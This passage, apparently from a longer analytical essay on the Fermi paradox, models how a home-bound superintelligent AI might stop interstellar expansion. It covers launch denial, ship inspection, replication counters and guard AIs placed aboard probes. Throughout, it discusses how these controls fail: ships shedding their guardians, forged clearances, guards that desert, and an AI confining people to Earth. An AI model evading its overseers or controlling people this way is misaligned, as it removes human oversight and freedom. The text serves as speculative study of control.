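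These survival chances are too high if a few settlements start most of the new ones. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes the same effect in simulated outbreaks, which often end early when a few people cause most of the infections. Suppose nine in ten settlements start no new ones, and the tenth starts twenty. R is still 2, but the chance that a lineage from one settlement survives falls from 80% to about 8%. Such an uneven pattern could easily arise if most settlements struggle to survive and a few become rich enough to build fleets.

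### Which goals reach the frontier

If a lineage survives, the settlers at its frontier are unlikely to be typical of those that left home. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that settlers want different things, that they can act on those wants without permission, and that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. He then asks how fast the leading settlers must be travelling, counting both flights and stops.

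Let G be the average number of new settlements that a frontier settlement founds at the next stage of the advance. If G is greater than 1, some settlers there could launch sooner or fly farther between stops, lose more ships, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G is exactly 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point, on average, only one of the ships launched from each frontier settlement survives to found another.

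The whole lineage can still grow, because G counts only settlements that keep up with the frontier. In Hanson's model, later generations tend to fall behind the frontier and multiply behind it.

Small differences in speed are enough for this selection. A group that travels 1% faster than its rivals is about a thousand light years ahead of them by the time it has crossed the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give every settlement the same abilities in their model, but they expect that settlements would vary in reality and that the fastest-expanding ones would dominate.

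Selection acts on what settlers do, whatever their reasons. Settlers who love exploring, settlers who fear pursuit, and machines with a fixed rule for when to launch could all stay at the frontier if they moved equally fast. Hanson expects frontier settlers to grow as fast as they can, spend little on luxuries, and care little about the state of a star system after their ships leave. Settlers who stop to send cargo home or look after those left behind will lose ground. If the home-bound AI sends a guardian with every ship, ships that get rid of their guardians may eventually take the lead.

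Hanson says this argument requires that settlers vary, that they pass on their behaviour fairly reliably, and that there are enough generations for the faster ones to win. Very rapid drift would weaken selection, because a fast settlement's descendants might be slow. Strong coordination would prevent selection. If every settlement worked for a million years to stop its neighbours and descendants from departing from a standard behaviour, the whole lineage could expand slowly or stop. But once enough settlers with different habits are far away and moving fast, no threat or reward from the centre can reach them in time.

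Selection also affects what an observer would see. In 1998, Hanson suggested that the frontier might pass like a fire, leaving large quiet regions with plenty of unused resources, because nearly everyone would be rushing to catch up. His later chapter weakens this suggestion considerably. A quiet interior is still possible, but if settlers leave even a little behind at a few places, the people or machines there can develop those places and then fill the empty stars around them.

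An expansion might not depend on any particular goal. In Olson's words, it is "robust against mutations" if each colony has its own reason to settle the next place. The first colony might want scientific data, the second more computers, and the third a buffer against the second. As long as each colony launches ships, the expansion continues even if their goals change.

An escaped lineage may still stop on its own, because a colony's goals can drift until it has no reason to expand. It might come to care only about its own planet and so become home-bound. If colonies that want to expand found three others on average, but only 40% of colonies want to, then R, the average number of new colonies per colony, is 1.2. A lineage from one colony of unknown wishes then has about a 13% chance of surviving. If only 30% want to expand, R is 0.9 and the lineage dies out or settles into a few isolated colonies.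 Selection can raise the share that want to expand, since colonies that stop have no successors to inherit their habits, but only if the lineage lasts long enough for the difference to build up.

### Hard travel, scarce sites and settlers who stop

Nothing so far shows that R would be above 1. If a settlement can launch a thousand ships in its lifetime, each ship needs more than a one in a thousand chance of founding another settlement for R to exceed 1. Dust grains, cosmic rays and breakdowns could make that impossible. If the risk per light year is constant, a ship with a 1% chance of surviving ten light years has a 0.01% chance of surviving twenty.

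Better construction helps a great deal, however. Hanson shows that if the risk is constant throughout the trip, halving it raises a ship's chance of survival to the square root of what it was. A chance of one in a million becomes one in a thousand, so a thousand of the tougher ships would produce as many survivors, on average, as a million of the others. Hard travel is therefore a convincing obstacle only if no practical shielding or repair system can reduce the risk enough.

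Settlers may also run out of places within reach. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this possibility the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a planet looks habitable but turns out to be impossible to settle. They define

η = f ρ d^3,

where f is the share of star systems that settlers can use, ρ is the number of systems per cubic light year, and d is the greatest distance a ship can travel. If the stars stood still, settlers could reach nearly all usable systems only when η was above about 0.88. Near the Sun, a range of ten light years gives η = 2.3f, so at least 38% of systems would have to be usable. With a range of twenty light years, 5% would be enough. With a range of five, even 100% would be too few.

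But stars move past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, and they carry their settlements with them. A settlement with no usable star in range can wait until one comes close. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that this motion alone would spread settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, however short the ships' range. The settlements would have to survive the wait. If each lasts T_s years on average and needs T_l years to settle another system while empty ones are plentiful, it founds T_s/T_l others, which is R. Once a population has filled the galaxy as far as it can, the share of usable systems it occupies is

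X = 1 − T_l / T_s,

and the population dies out if T_s is less than T_l.

Even then, pockets of settlement may survive. In one of their simulations, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but took about 210,000 years to found another, so R was roughly 0.6. Clusters still persisted where usable stars were close together, because neighbours resettled each other's systems after the settlements there died out. Astronomers in another galaxy would be unlikely to notice such pockets, but a home-bound AI could not assume that a failing lineage had gone. If the settlers in one pocket later built ships with a longer range, they could start spreading again.

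Scarcity is less of an obstacle for replicators than for people, who need somewhere they can live. A replicator may need only rock, metal and starlight, which most star systems probably have. Gaps between galaxies may not be much of an obstacle either. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) modelled self-copying craft spreading across a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no single jump longer than 60 million light years. The home galaxy had 148 others within range, and the shortest route to a galaxy was on average about 1% longer than a straight line. This assumes that the craft can survive such jumps, which take hundreds of millions of years at a tenth of the speed of light.

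The remaining possibility is that settlers arrive, build a home and don't want to go on. Wiley describes a model by the engineer Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony either sends out more colonies or never does, with a fixed chance of each. If too few colonies send out others, the ones that stay put eventually enclose them and the expansion stops. In one run, every colony had six neighbouring sites and a one in three chance of wanting to expand. An expanding colony with five empty sites around it would produce an average of 1.7 colonies that also wanted to expand, so the branching calculation suggests a fair chance of survival. But neighbours compete for the same sites, and in this run all the expanding colonies ended up trapped. Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, likewise found that settlers could occupy many systems and still be unlikely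 to reach the Sun, depending on their ships' range and their willingness to continue.

*Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* adds that in some models of spreading, a fraction of sites is never visited. That could explain why nobody has come to Earth. It explains much less well why other galaxies look untouched, because an expansion that misses some of a galaxy's stars could still change most of them.

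Wiley then changed two assumptions in Landis's model. If colonies can die, gaps open in the shell and expanding colonies behind it can get through, as long as colonies survive long enough to keep the whole lineage from dying out first. If colonies can change their minds, even very rarely, some colony on the shell eventually starts launching ships again, and given enough time the settlers reach every site. Goal drift can thus end an expansion or restart one. Settlers who stop form a lasting barrier only if neither they nor their successors ever change their minds.

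## Ways of preventing departures, and what each lets through

To prevent escapes, a home-bound AI can deny others the means to launch, inspect ships and watch for launches, build machines with a limited ability to reproduce, or put a guard aboard everything that leaves. Any of these methods can fail, and some let something through even when they work as intended, because they restrict expansion without preventing it.

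### Denying the means to launch

Fast ships need a great deal of energy. A one-tonne ship at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^17 joules, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A large nuclear reactor producing one gigawatt would take 14 years to supply that much, even if the launcher wasted none of it. An AI that rationed energy strictly enough could prevent such a launch without searching any ships. But humanity already generates that much electricity every day and a half, so the AI would have to keep track of how people use their power or leave them with much less of it.

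Whether this is enough depends on how light a replicator can be. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the mass between 30 grams and 500 tonnes. The upper figure comes from a detailed 1980 design that used very conservative technology. The lower figure is based on living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, but a replicator would also need a computer and a way to gather material from an asteroid.

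A departing object must be heavier than the replicator, because it also needs a way to stop. Slowing a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket of about 35 tonnes. A 1-kilogram probe without a braking rocket can stop only in very distant galaxies, after the expansion of the universe has slowed it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a much slower 10-kilogram probe, travelling at one percent of the speed of light.

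| Probe | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy in joules | Time for a one-gigawatt power station to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Ivliev) | 0.01 | 4.5 × 10^13 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 tonne | 0.1 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 14 years |
| 1 kg, no braking rocket (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 0.99 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 17 years |
| 5 kg, antimatter rocket (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 0.99 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 87 years |
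| 35 tonnes, fission rocket (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 0.5 | 4.9 × 10^20 | 15,000 years |
| 15 tonnes, fusion rocket (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 0.8 | 9.0 × 10^20 | 28,000 years |

The energy needed for a launch rises with the square of its speed, and faster than that close to the speed of light, so rationing energy prevents fast launches much better than slow ones. A 30-gram replicator with no rocket, travelling at one percent of the speed of light, has about as much energy as 4,000 litres of petrol. No AI could ration energy tightly enough to prevent that launch without also stopping most other human activity.

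If replicators have to be large, the AI's task is far easier. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, assumes a ship of ten million tonnes including fuel, because it has to carry a whole set of robots and the beginnings of a factory. Launching it at even one percent of the speed of light would take as much energy as the world now generates as electricity in 400 years.

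The AI could also control launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer fixed launchers to rockets because a rocket wastes most of its energy accelerating its own fuel. One option is a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pulls a probe along. Even with an acceleration of 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would have to be about 460,000 kilometres long to bring a probe to a tenth of the speed of light. That is farther than from Earth to the Moon, and nobody could build it in secret. But the length grows with the square of the speed, so one percent of the speed of light needs only 4,600 kilometres, and a thousandth needs 46. Another option is a laser that pushes a sail, which needs no track.

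Industrial capacity can grow quickly from a small start. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an automated mine on Mercury that begins with one square kilometre of solar panels and uses their power to make more panels. In their calculation, the mine dismantles Mercury in 31 years and turns it into a swarm of collectors around the Sun, removing most of the mass in the last four years. An AI that ignored such a mine until it looked dangerous would have little time left to act.

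The AI's own equipment is also a risk. If it collected the Sun's light as efficiently as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, one second of its power could launch about 140 million one-tonne probes at a tenth of the speed of light. Someone who briefly gained control of it could start a larger expansion than all the people the AI had kept from building launchers could have started.

Denying people knowledge is harder still. DNA can store about 10^21 bits per gram, so a 10^15-bit design for a replicator would fit in a millionth of a gram. The AI can more easily control the factories that would turn the design into a machine.

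If denial works completely, only the AI can send anything out, so no expansion happens unless the AI starts it. A ban on only fast or heavy ships still lets small, slow ones leave.

### Inspecting ships and watching for launches

An AI that lets people travel within the Solar System has to tell harmless ships from ones that could found a settlement. If it allowed telescopes and forbade replicators, it would have to decide what counts as a replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying several couples, life support, a large database and a factory is one, since its passengers and their children could eventually build another ship. Ivliev adds that an expansion doesn't need machines that copy themselves completely. Machines that can repair themselves, make most of their parts and use stored spares for the rest could still launch new probes from time to time. An inspector therefore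 has to judge what the people and machines aboard might build after decades of work.

A spacecraft is easier to detect while its engine is running. Ellery reports estimates from the 1990s by the engineer Robert Zubrin that X-rays from a starship's fusion engine would be detectable from about one light year, and visible light from an antimatter engine from about 100 light years if the exhaust points towards the observer. If the fusion engine were only as far away as Neptune is from the Sun, it would look over four million times as bright as it does from a light year, so a home-bound AI would be very unlikely to miss it.

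A fixed launcher would also be conspicuous if it worked fast. To bring the one-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light over a year, it would have to deliver 14 gigawatts on average. At the 50% efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would give off another 14 gigawatts as heat. An asteroid almost four kilometres across gives off about that much near Earth's orbit, so an AI with a good catalogue of asteroids would notice the new heat source. Launching Ivliev's probe over a year would take only 1.4 megawatts, less than one large wind turbine produces, which would be easy to hide among thousands of mines and factories.

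After the launch, the engine is off and the probe is cold. Ivliev's probe would pass Neptune's orbit in about 17 days. If each sensor could spot a 10-kilogram object a million kilometres away, the AI would need about 80 million sensors to surround the Sun at Neptune's distance. At a tonne each, they would use as much material as an asteroid some 400 metres across, so an AI with a mature space industry could probably build them. The sensors could tell a probe from a meteoroid by its speed, because no natural object in the Solar System moves at 3,000 kilometres a second. Small launches could therefore get past an AI that watches only for heat and bright engines, but probably not past one that has surrounded the Solar System with sensors.

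A very slow launch might get through even then, because it could look natural. Voyager 1 is leaving at about 17 kilometres a second, and a comet can reach that speed after passing close to Jupiter. A replicator frozen inside a lump of ice could leave just as slowly, using less than 0.01% of the energy per tonne that a ship needs to reach 1% of the speed of light. It would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect that designers could make probes inert enough for intergalactic flights, which take far longer. The AI would have to examine every comet that leaves the Solar System to catch a disguised replicator. It would have plenty of time, since a comet at that speed would take more than eight years to reach Neptune's orbit, and a fast pursuer could catch it long afterwards.

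An AI that misses a ship's departure may still notice its arrival. A ship can brake with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Ellery reports that the radio waves from this braking would be detectable from about 1,000 light years. But the AI would not see a ship braking at Proxima Centauri until four years after it happened, and would then have to send something after it.

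Inspection requires access to every ship, and detection requires sensors in every direction. Both also need interceptors that can act in time. They typically fail through a mistake about what a ship can do or whether an object is a ship at all. Even without mistakes, departures that the AI permits can lead to expansion. An AI that searches only for weapons and rival superintelligences would let a ship full of peaceful farmers leave, and their descendants could settle the galaxy.

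### Limits on reproduction

The AI may want its own self-reproducing machines, for example to mine asteroids. It can build limits into them so that an escaped machine has few or no descendants.

In 2022, Ellery proposed a physical counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, and human cells stop dividing after about fifty divisions. In Ellery's design, a tail of blank memory cells hangs from each machine's stored instructions. Before building a copy, the machine removes one memory cell from its own tail, then gives the copy a tail of the same reduced length. Copying stops when no memory cells are left in the tail. Ellery considers removing a physical part more robust than changing a number in software.

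The length of the tail makes an enormous difference to the final population. If every machine, old or new, makes r copies in each round, one machine becomes

P = (1 + r)^i

machines after i rounds. With two copies per round, 13 rounds give 1.6 million machines, which Ellery uses as an example of a limited population. With 24 rounds there are 282 billion (Ellery's paper says 424 billion, but that does not follow from its formula), about one for every star in the galaxy. A tail just eleven cells too long would be enough to turn one into the other.

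Limiting the number of generations does not help if each machine can make unlimited copies. Armstrong and Sandberg show that a civilization could aim probes directly at every galaxy within reach instead of spreading from one to the next. Those probes would then launch others at the stars around them. Two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star, so a counter that stopped replication after the third would not prevent this.

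The AI therefore also has to limit how many copies each machine makes, and Ellery's design is less secure here. It should be reliable if each machine makes one copy per round. Making two copies with identical tails requires a second counter, and if that counter jams, the machine may go on copying without limit. Ellery compares this to cancer and concludes that such machines need several layers of protection.

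The last layer is a computer virus that each machine carries in its own memory. If the machine starts a third copy in one round, the virus attacks the neural networks that control it. Setting all the connections to zero might not be enough, because tiny metal whiskers can grow across gaps in a circuit and reconnect it. Ellery suggests overwriting the networks so that they can only output their own settings. This would stop a machine that counts correctly but ignores the limit. It might not stop one whose counter has jammed at two, because the third copy would not trigger the virus.

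A more basic weakness is that the machine builds its copies' tails itself, so it must be able to make blank memory cells. A fault, an intruder or a redesign could lead it to make too many. Most human cancers get around the limit on cell division similarly, by switching on an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. Error correction can protect the tail-building instructions from accidental changes, but not from deliberate ones.

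Withholding a necessary supply avoids this problem. Ellery and Eiben proposed controlling machines on the Moon by cutting off resources that come from a central store. Ellery notes that this would not work for an interstellar probe, which has to live off what it finds. The AI could instead send a starship out with a fixed stock of some part that it cannot make, such as an advanced processor. If every machine needs one and the ship carries 1,000 spares, the lineage can never exceed 1,001 machines, however many generations it lasts. Unlike a failed counter, which can let the population grow exponentially, a stock of parts only runs down. The limit holds until some machine learns to make the part or do without it, which an intelligent machine might well manage in a million years.

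### Machines that may reproduce and machines that may not

In Barlow's scheme, each ship carries exploring robots and a slow assembler, which together build a large factory on arrival. Factories at some stars, called "branch nodes", send out more ships, while those at "end nodes" send none. After the first million or so systems, each branch node would send out only about ten complete ships. It would explore the other nearby stars with probes that have no assembler. These could report back but not reproduce, and would eventually run out of fuel.

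Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about a thousand, leaving perhaps 400 million in a galaxy of 400 billion stars. Dangerous copying errors would be rarer, but the expansion would continue, as Barlow intends, since the aim is to explore the whole galaxy. Each branch node would still produce ten complete ships, and a lineage needs only one successor to continue. A home-bound AI would have to move the dividing line to the edge of its home region, so that machines inside could reproduce but nothing that left ever could.

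Barlow also proposes a check on the whole system. Every 100 years, the nearest colonies would ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would stop building replicators and tell the colonies farther out to do the same. This is safer than a rule to obey any order to stop, because a machine that has lost contact with home stops by default. It still relies on distant machines to ask honestly and to stop if no answer comes. A forged "yes" would also keep them building. Barlow recognizes a similar problem with software updates, which could carry viruses along with improvements.

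Another safeguard is to have a machine switch itself off if it has changed too much. Living cells with damage beyond repair often destroy themselves for the same purpose. Chen and colleagues consider a kill code that stops a new machine from gathering materials if it falls outside a range of acceptable designs, which the designers define. They fear this code could give rise to predators that eat only the original machines, because a single mutation could affect both how a machine recognizes its own kind and what it consumes.

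They advise keeping recognition and foraging as separate systems and programming no such shutdown. But they want the number of probes to keep growing, which such predators would prevent. A home-bound AI wants growth to end, so it has less reason to follow this advice. Relying on such predators would still be unwise, since in the model they leave many machines alive. The AI could have the kill code disable the equipment for making copies, and keep that code separate from whatever tells the machine what to mine.

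Ivliev argues that the danger of replicators does not justify a complete ban. A civilization can forbid uncontrolled replication and still allow probes that cannot reproduce, local manufacturing under strict rules, or replication up to a limit. Justifying a ban on all of these requires showing that every kind of independent machine around another star is a bad idea, which is much harder. Such machines could also maintain copies of things that a disaster in one place would destroy. If p is the chance of such a disaster, V the value of what would be lost, and c the resources needed to maintain copies elsewhere, the copies are worth having whenever pV is greater than c. Because small probes take so little energy, Ivliev expects many civilizations to meet this condition.

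This is a convincing reply to people who want no replicators at all, but a weaker argument about a home-bound AI. An archive near another star is no use to an AI that cares only about Earth's forests unless something from the archive can come back and replant them. The formula also leaves out the chance that the copies become a threat. If r is the expected loss from that, the condition becomes pV > c + r, and for an AI that doesn't trust its machines, r could be far larger than c.

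Bounded replication can also produce a very large number of sites. In Ivliev's example, each successful probe produces two or three more, and after a few million years there are between a million and a billion sites. The launching civilization is supposed to be able to shut down each one, but an order to a site 1,000 light years away would take 1,000 years to arrive. An astronomer might never notice these small sites, but something from Earth would have spread across a large part of the galaxy even though every limit held.

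### A guard aboard every ship

The last method lets ships leave but puts the AI's authority aboard. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes this as a way for human civilization to govern space. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Between galaxies, news of a crime could take millions of years to reach anyone able to punish it, so Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent violations before they happen.

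The idea is an old one, but Forethought takes it most directly from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. As Forethought quotes it, the supplement mentions a superintelligent nightwatchman on every colonizing probe as one possible way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought develops this remark into a full set of powers:

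- The guard keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or cannot interfere with it.
- It stops any ship from leaving unless the ship carries a copy of the guard. It also enforces limits on racing for new stars.
- It prevents a short list of forbidden acts, such as creating suffering on an astronomical scale or setting off a disaster that could destroy other star systems. For this it needs to see how the colony uses its computers and other resources.
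- It accepts changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote.

Forethought also suggests that guards might enforce contracts between distant colonies and collect taxes. Otherwise, they should leave colonists to govern themselves.

Copying the guard onto every onward ship extends control to every later colony without any order from Earth, whereas a guard on the first ship alone would control only one colony. But copying also makes the guard part of a replicator, with everything that can go wrong in a long line of copies. If one ship leaves without a guard, or with a defective one, nothing ensures that its descendants will carry a working one. The AI must therefore be able to detect and stop unguarded ships at home, and every guard must be able to do the same around its own star.

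Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot reproduce, because it thinks they pose no threat. This makes sense if guarded settlers are about to fill the galaxy, since a slow replicator would find every star occupied. It is a poor rule for a home-bound AI that leaves the stars empty. Even at Voyager 1's speed, a replicator could cross the galaxy in less than two billion years, and nobody would be there to stop it when it arrived. Forethought does want guards in place before the first dangerous probe leaves, since a guard sent later might be unable to catch or overpower the colony.

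Forethought asks for guards that are 100% reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, is far below one. With 100 billion colonies, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be much less than one in 100 billion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software could eventually achieve this. It says it would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules.

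The designers also have to choose between identical guards and varied ones. If every colony uses the same design, a bug in it affects them all. Different designs are unlikely to share a bug, but using more of them raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the guards are identical, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. With 100 independent designs, each used in a hundredth of the colonies, a failure everywhere is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed is 63%. On average, 1% of colonies have a flawed guard in both cases.

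If a failure harms only the colony where it happens, varied designs are better because most colonies will survive. If one unguarded colony can destroy all the others or start an unlimited expansion, a single design is better because it has a 99% chance of no failure in any colony. But a flaw could make the guards hostile rather than just careless, and if the guards were identical, the home-bound AI would then face an enemy that already controlled every colony.

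Guards of different designs on the same ship might reduce both risks. If three of them had to agree before the ship could leave, the colony would need to defeat all three. But no single guard could then have a decisive advantage over everything else aboard, so the three would have to work together and watch one another. This is the same regress that makes distant sentries a problem for a home-bound AI.

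Forethought mentions two other drawbacks. Bad rules might be almost impossible to change, but making rules easier to change would also help hostile people change them. And the guards would probably have to monitor every large industrial site, which some colonists would find intolerable. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another.

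### Policing for safety and policing for confinement

A home-bound AI can use these methods for two purposes. An AI that polices for safety tries to prevent harm to its home or its creators, so it allows any departure that it considers harmless or can supervise. An AI that polices for confinement tries to stop anything that comes from Earth, however peaceful, from spreading through space. It can permit a telescope that never reproduces, but it can't permit any expansion.

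| Method | What the AI does for safety | What the AI does for confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the means to launch | Forbids launchers that could serve as weapons | Forbids every launcher that could send a replicator to another star |
| Inspection and detection | Stops weapons and rival superintelligences | Stops anything that could reproduce elsewhere |
| Limits on reproduction | Keeps the number of machines at a level it can manage | Sends out only machines that cannot reproduce |
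| Guards | Lets settlers go with a guard aboard | Uses guards only to turn ships back or destroy them |

Only confinement would keep the sky empty, but a home-bound AI would police departures mostly for safety. An AI that wants to protect Earth from attack gains nothing by stopping settlers who could never attack it. If it trusts its guards to prevent attacks, it can let the settlers leave. They might then fill the galaxy under close supervision, and their collectors and engines would be as visible as those of unguarded settlers.

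Confinement is the better way to achieve safety if the AI cannot make reliable guards. Its rule is also simpler. An AI that allows guarded ships has to check that every guard is genuine and working, while one that allows no settlers can treat any ship carrying the means to reproduce to another star as a violation. But it also has to deal with everyone who would have accepted a guard and left openly, and who may now try to leave in secret.

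Supervised expansion could be hard to detect. Ivliev expects cautious machines to spread in small numbers, stay dormant most of the time, and use too little power to be detected from another star. A survey that looked for galaxies with large amounts of waste heat found none that were obviously dominated by a civilization, but it could not have detected an expansion like this. A home-bound AI might prefer this kind of expansion to avoid attention or to keep its guards' work manageable. It would have to include these limits in the guards' rules, because settlers free to use their stars as they liked would eventually build something large enough to see.

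## How policing changes the chance of expansion from Earth

An AI that polices for confinement could stop a million ships and still fail by missing one. Its chance of failure depends on how often anyone tries to leave, how many ships get through, what happens to them afterward, and how long the attempts continue.

### Small leaks over long times

Let a be the number of attempts each year to leave with the means to reproduce elsewhere. Let f be the leak fraction, the share of those attempts that policing fails to stop, and let s be the chance that an escaped lineage survives and keeps spreading. The expected number of successful lineages per year is

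λ = a f s.

Adding this up over all the years gives a total expected number, Λ. If escapes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−Λ).

Nobody knows any of the inputs, so these values are only illustrative. Suppose there is one attempt a year and s is 0.2, roughly the survival chance of a lineage in which each settlement founds 1.1 others on average. If the AI stops nobody, a successful lineage sets out every five years on average. If the AI misses one attempt in a million, the average wait is five million years, which still means about 200 successful lineages over a billion years. To keep the billion-year risk near 1%, the AI needs a leak fraction of about 5 × 10^-11, or one miss in 20 billion attempts.

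| Leak fraction | Chance of expansion within 1,000 years | Within a million years | Within a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no policing) | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 10^-3 | 18% | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 10^-6 | 0.02% | 18% | Almost 1 |
| 10^-9 | 0.00002% | 0.02% | 18% |
| 5 × 10^-11 | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Three barriers could achieve the lowest of these leak fractions if each missed about one attempt in 2,700 and they failed independently. The barriers might be control of the factories, inspection of ships, and interceptors at the edge of the home region. But if one attempt in a million gets past all three for the same reason, such as a forged clearance that every system accepts, the leak fraction cannot fall below one in a million.

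People who want to leave will also look for such weaknesses. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* describes a scenario in which would-be settlers look for a way past the authorities' ban, and warns that control gets harder as technology advances. Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, argues that economic and technological progress brings large projects within reach of smaller groups. So the number of attempts could rise. With 1,000 attempts a year instead of one, the AI would need a leak fraction of 5 × 10^-14 to keep the same 1% risk.

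The AI may not know its own leak fraction. Suppose it is 99% sure that the fraction is 10^-12 but thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 10^-6. The chance of expansion over a billion years is then about 1%, because something will almost certainly escape if the flaw exists and almost certainly nothing will if it doesn't. Putting the average leak fraction, about 10^-8, into the formula gives 86%, which is far too high. Nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw, so the AI should look for it before trying to improve on 10^-12.

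### Ending the attempts

The total stays small if the yearly rate falls fast enough. Suppose the rate starts at 2 × 10^-7, as it would with a leak fraction of one in a million, and then decays exponentially over a thousand years:

λ(t) = 2 × 10^-7 × e^(−t/1000).

The total is then 2 × 10^-7 × 1,000, or 2 × 10^-4, however long the AI lasts. If the starting rate instead stayed constant for a billion years, it would produce 200 lineages, a million times as many.

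A slower decline may not be enough. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that a constant risk of destruction makes destruction certain eventually, while a risk that falls faster than in inverse proportion to time adds up to a finite total. The same mathematics applies to a ban. Suppose its failure rate is 2 × 10^-7 per year in year 1,000. If the rate then falls with the square root of time, the total from that year to year one billion is 0.4, giving a 33% chance of expansion. If it falls in inverse proportion to time, the total is about 0.003 and still growing very slowly. If it falls with the square of time, the total never exceeds 0.0002.

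In any year, halving the number of attempts helps as much as halving the leak fraction. Over a billion years, however, ending the ability to leave is much more useful than catching those who leave, because attempts can end permanently, while interceptors must keep working for as long as anyone might try.

Attempts to leave Earth end permanently only if nobody is left, or if the survivors and all their descendants have lost either the ability or the wish to go. The AI would also have to stop building machines that could leave. Taking away people's launchers is not enough by itself, because people who remember how to build launchers can build more. Persuading nearly everyone to stay may not be enough either. If one determined group tries to leave each century, the AI still needs a leak fraction of 5 × 10^-9 to keep the billion-year risk at 1%.

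### Four worlds

What the AI does matters less than who is still able to leave, as four possible futures for Earth illustrate.

In the first case, everyone is dead and the AI is inert. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests how this might happen. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, or that change whenever it examines them. It could become powerful before these faults led it to destroy itself and its makers. People would make no more attempts, so Λ would depend mostly on what was already out there.

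One commenter objected that the AI might have launched replicators before it failed, or that some of its makers might survive and spread. Even small machines that could copy themselves in space but couldn't fly to other stars might drift from comet to comet and fill the galaxy in about a billion years. Raiden replied that an unstable AI would probably reach destructive technologies before it could build interstellar replicators, and that any replicators intelligent enough to succeed might be unstable too. If a replicator has a 1% chance of escaping, and s is again 0.2, the expected number of lineages is 0.002. Unlike a leak, this risk does not recur every year.

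An inert AI would also do nothing about any new intelligent species. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. Perhaps no other species would build ships in that time, but if one did, nothing would stop it.

In the second world, people are alive and the AI is indifferent to what they do. With the illustrative numbers, the chance that a successful lineage has left Earth reaches 99% after 23 years, even though the AI itself has no interest in space.

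In the third case, people are alive and the AI confines them. The outcome depends on the leak fraction and how long the AI can keep it low.

In the fourth, the AI lets people leave with a guard aboard every ship. Expansion begins almost as soon as it would under an indifferent AI, and the guards can only limit how fast it goes and how much it changes. Suppose the settlers eventually have 100 billion settlements and the AI wants no more than a 1% chance that any guard loses control over a billion years. Each guard's yearly chance of failure must then be at most about 10^-22.

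| World | Expected lineages over a billion years | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dead, AI inert | 0.002 | Whether a replicator has already escaped |
| People alive, AI indifferent | 200 million | Whether people can build the ships |
| People alive and confined | 200 with a leak fraction of 10^-6, or 0.01 with 5 × 10^-11 | Whether policing ever lapses |
| Departures under guard | 200 million, all with guards at first | Whether the guards keep the settlements small and quiet |

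Once settlers have taken every star, later departures add nothing, so the two totals of 200 million only mean that expansion is certain.

A guarded expansion of machines that used little energy might still leave the sky looking empty. If so, as Ivliev suggests, searching detailed images of the Moon for alien artefacts might be a better test than searching only for huge energy use. But the sky would look empty because the machines were quiet, and an AI with distant ambitions might have the same reasons to be quiet.

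### How policing can make an escape likelier

A home-bound AI that starts policing does not always reduce the risk. One reason is that its guards could become the offshoots it fears. Suppose that having n guards lowers the leak fraction to c/n, but that each guard can reproduce and has a yearly chance d of deserting beyond the AI's reach. The rate of successful lineages is then

λ = s (ac/n + nd).

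The first term falls as the AI adds guards, while the second rises. The rate is lowest when n is the square root of ac/d. With one attempt a year, c = 0.001 and d = 10^-9, the best number is 1,000 guards. About 400 lineages would still escape in a billion years, half of them founded by deserting guards. If the AI built 10,000 guards instead, the total would rise to about 2,000. To reduce the total to 0.01, it would need about 40 million guards, each with a yearly chance of deserting below one in a quintillion. Posting guards to watch the guards only adds more machines that could desert. If the guards cannot reproduce, the second term is zero.

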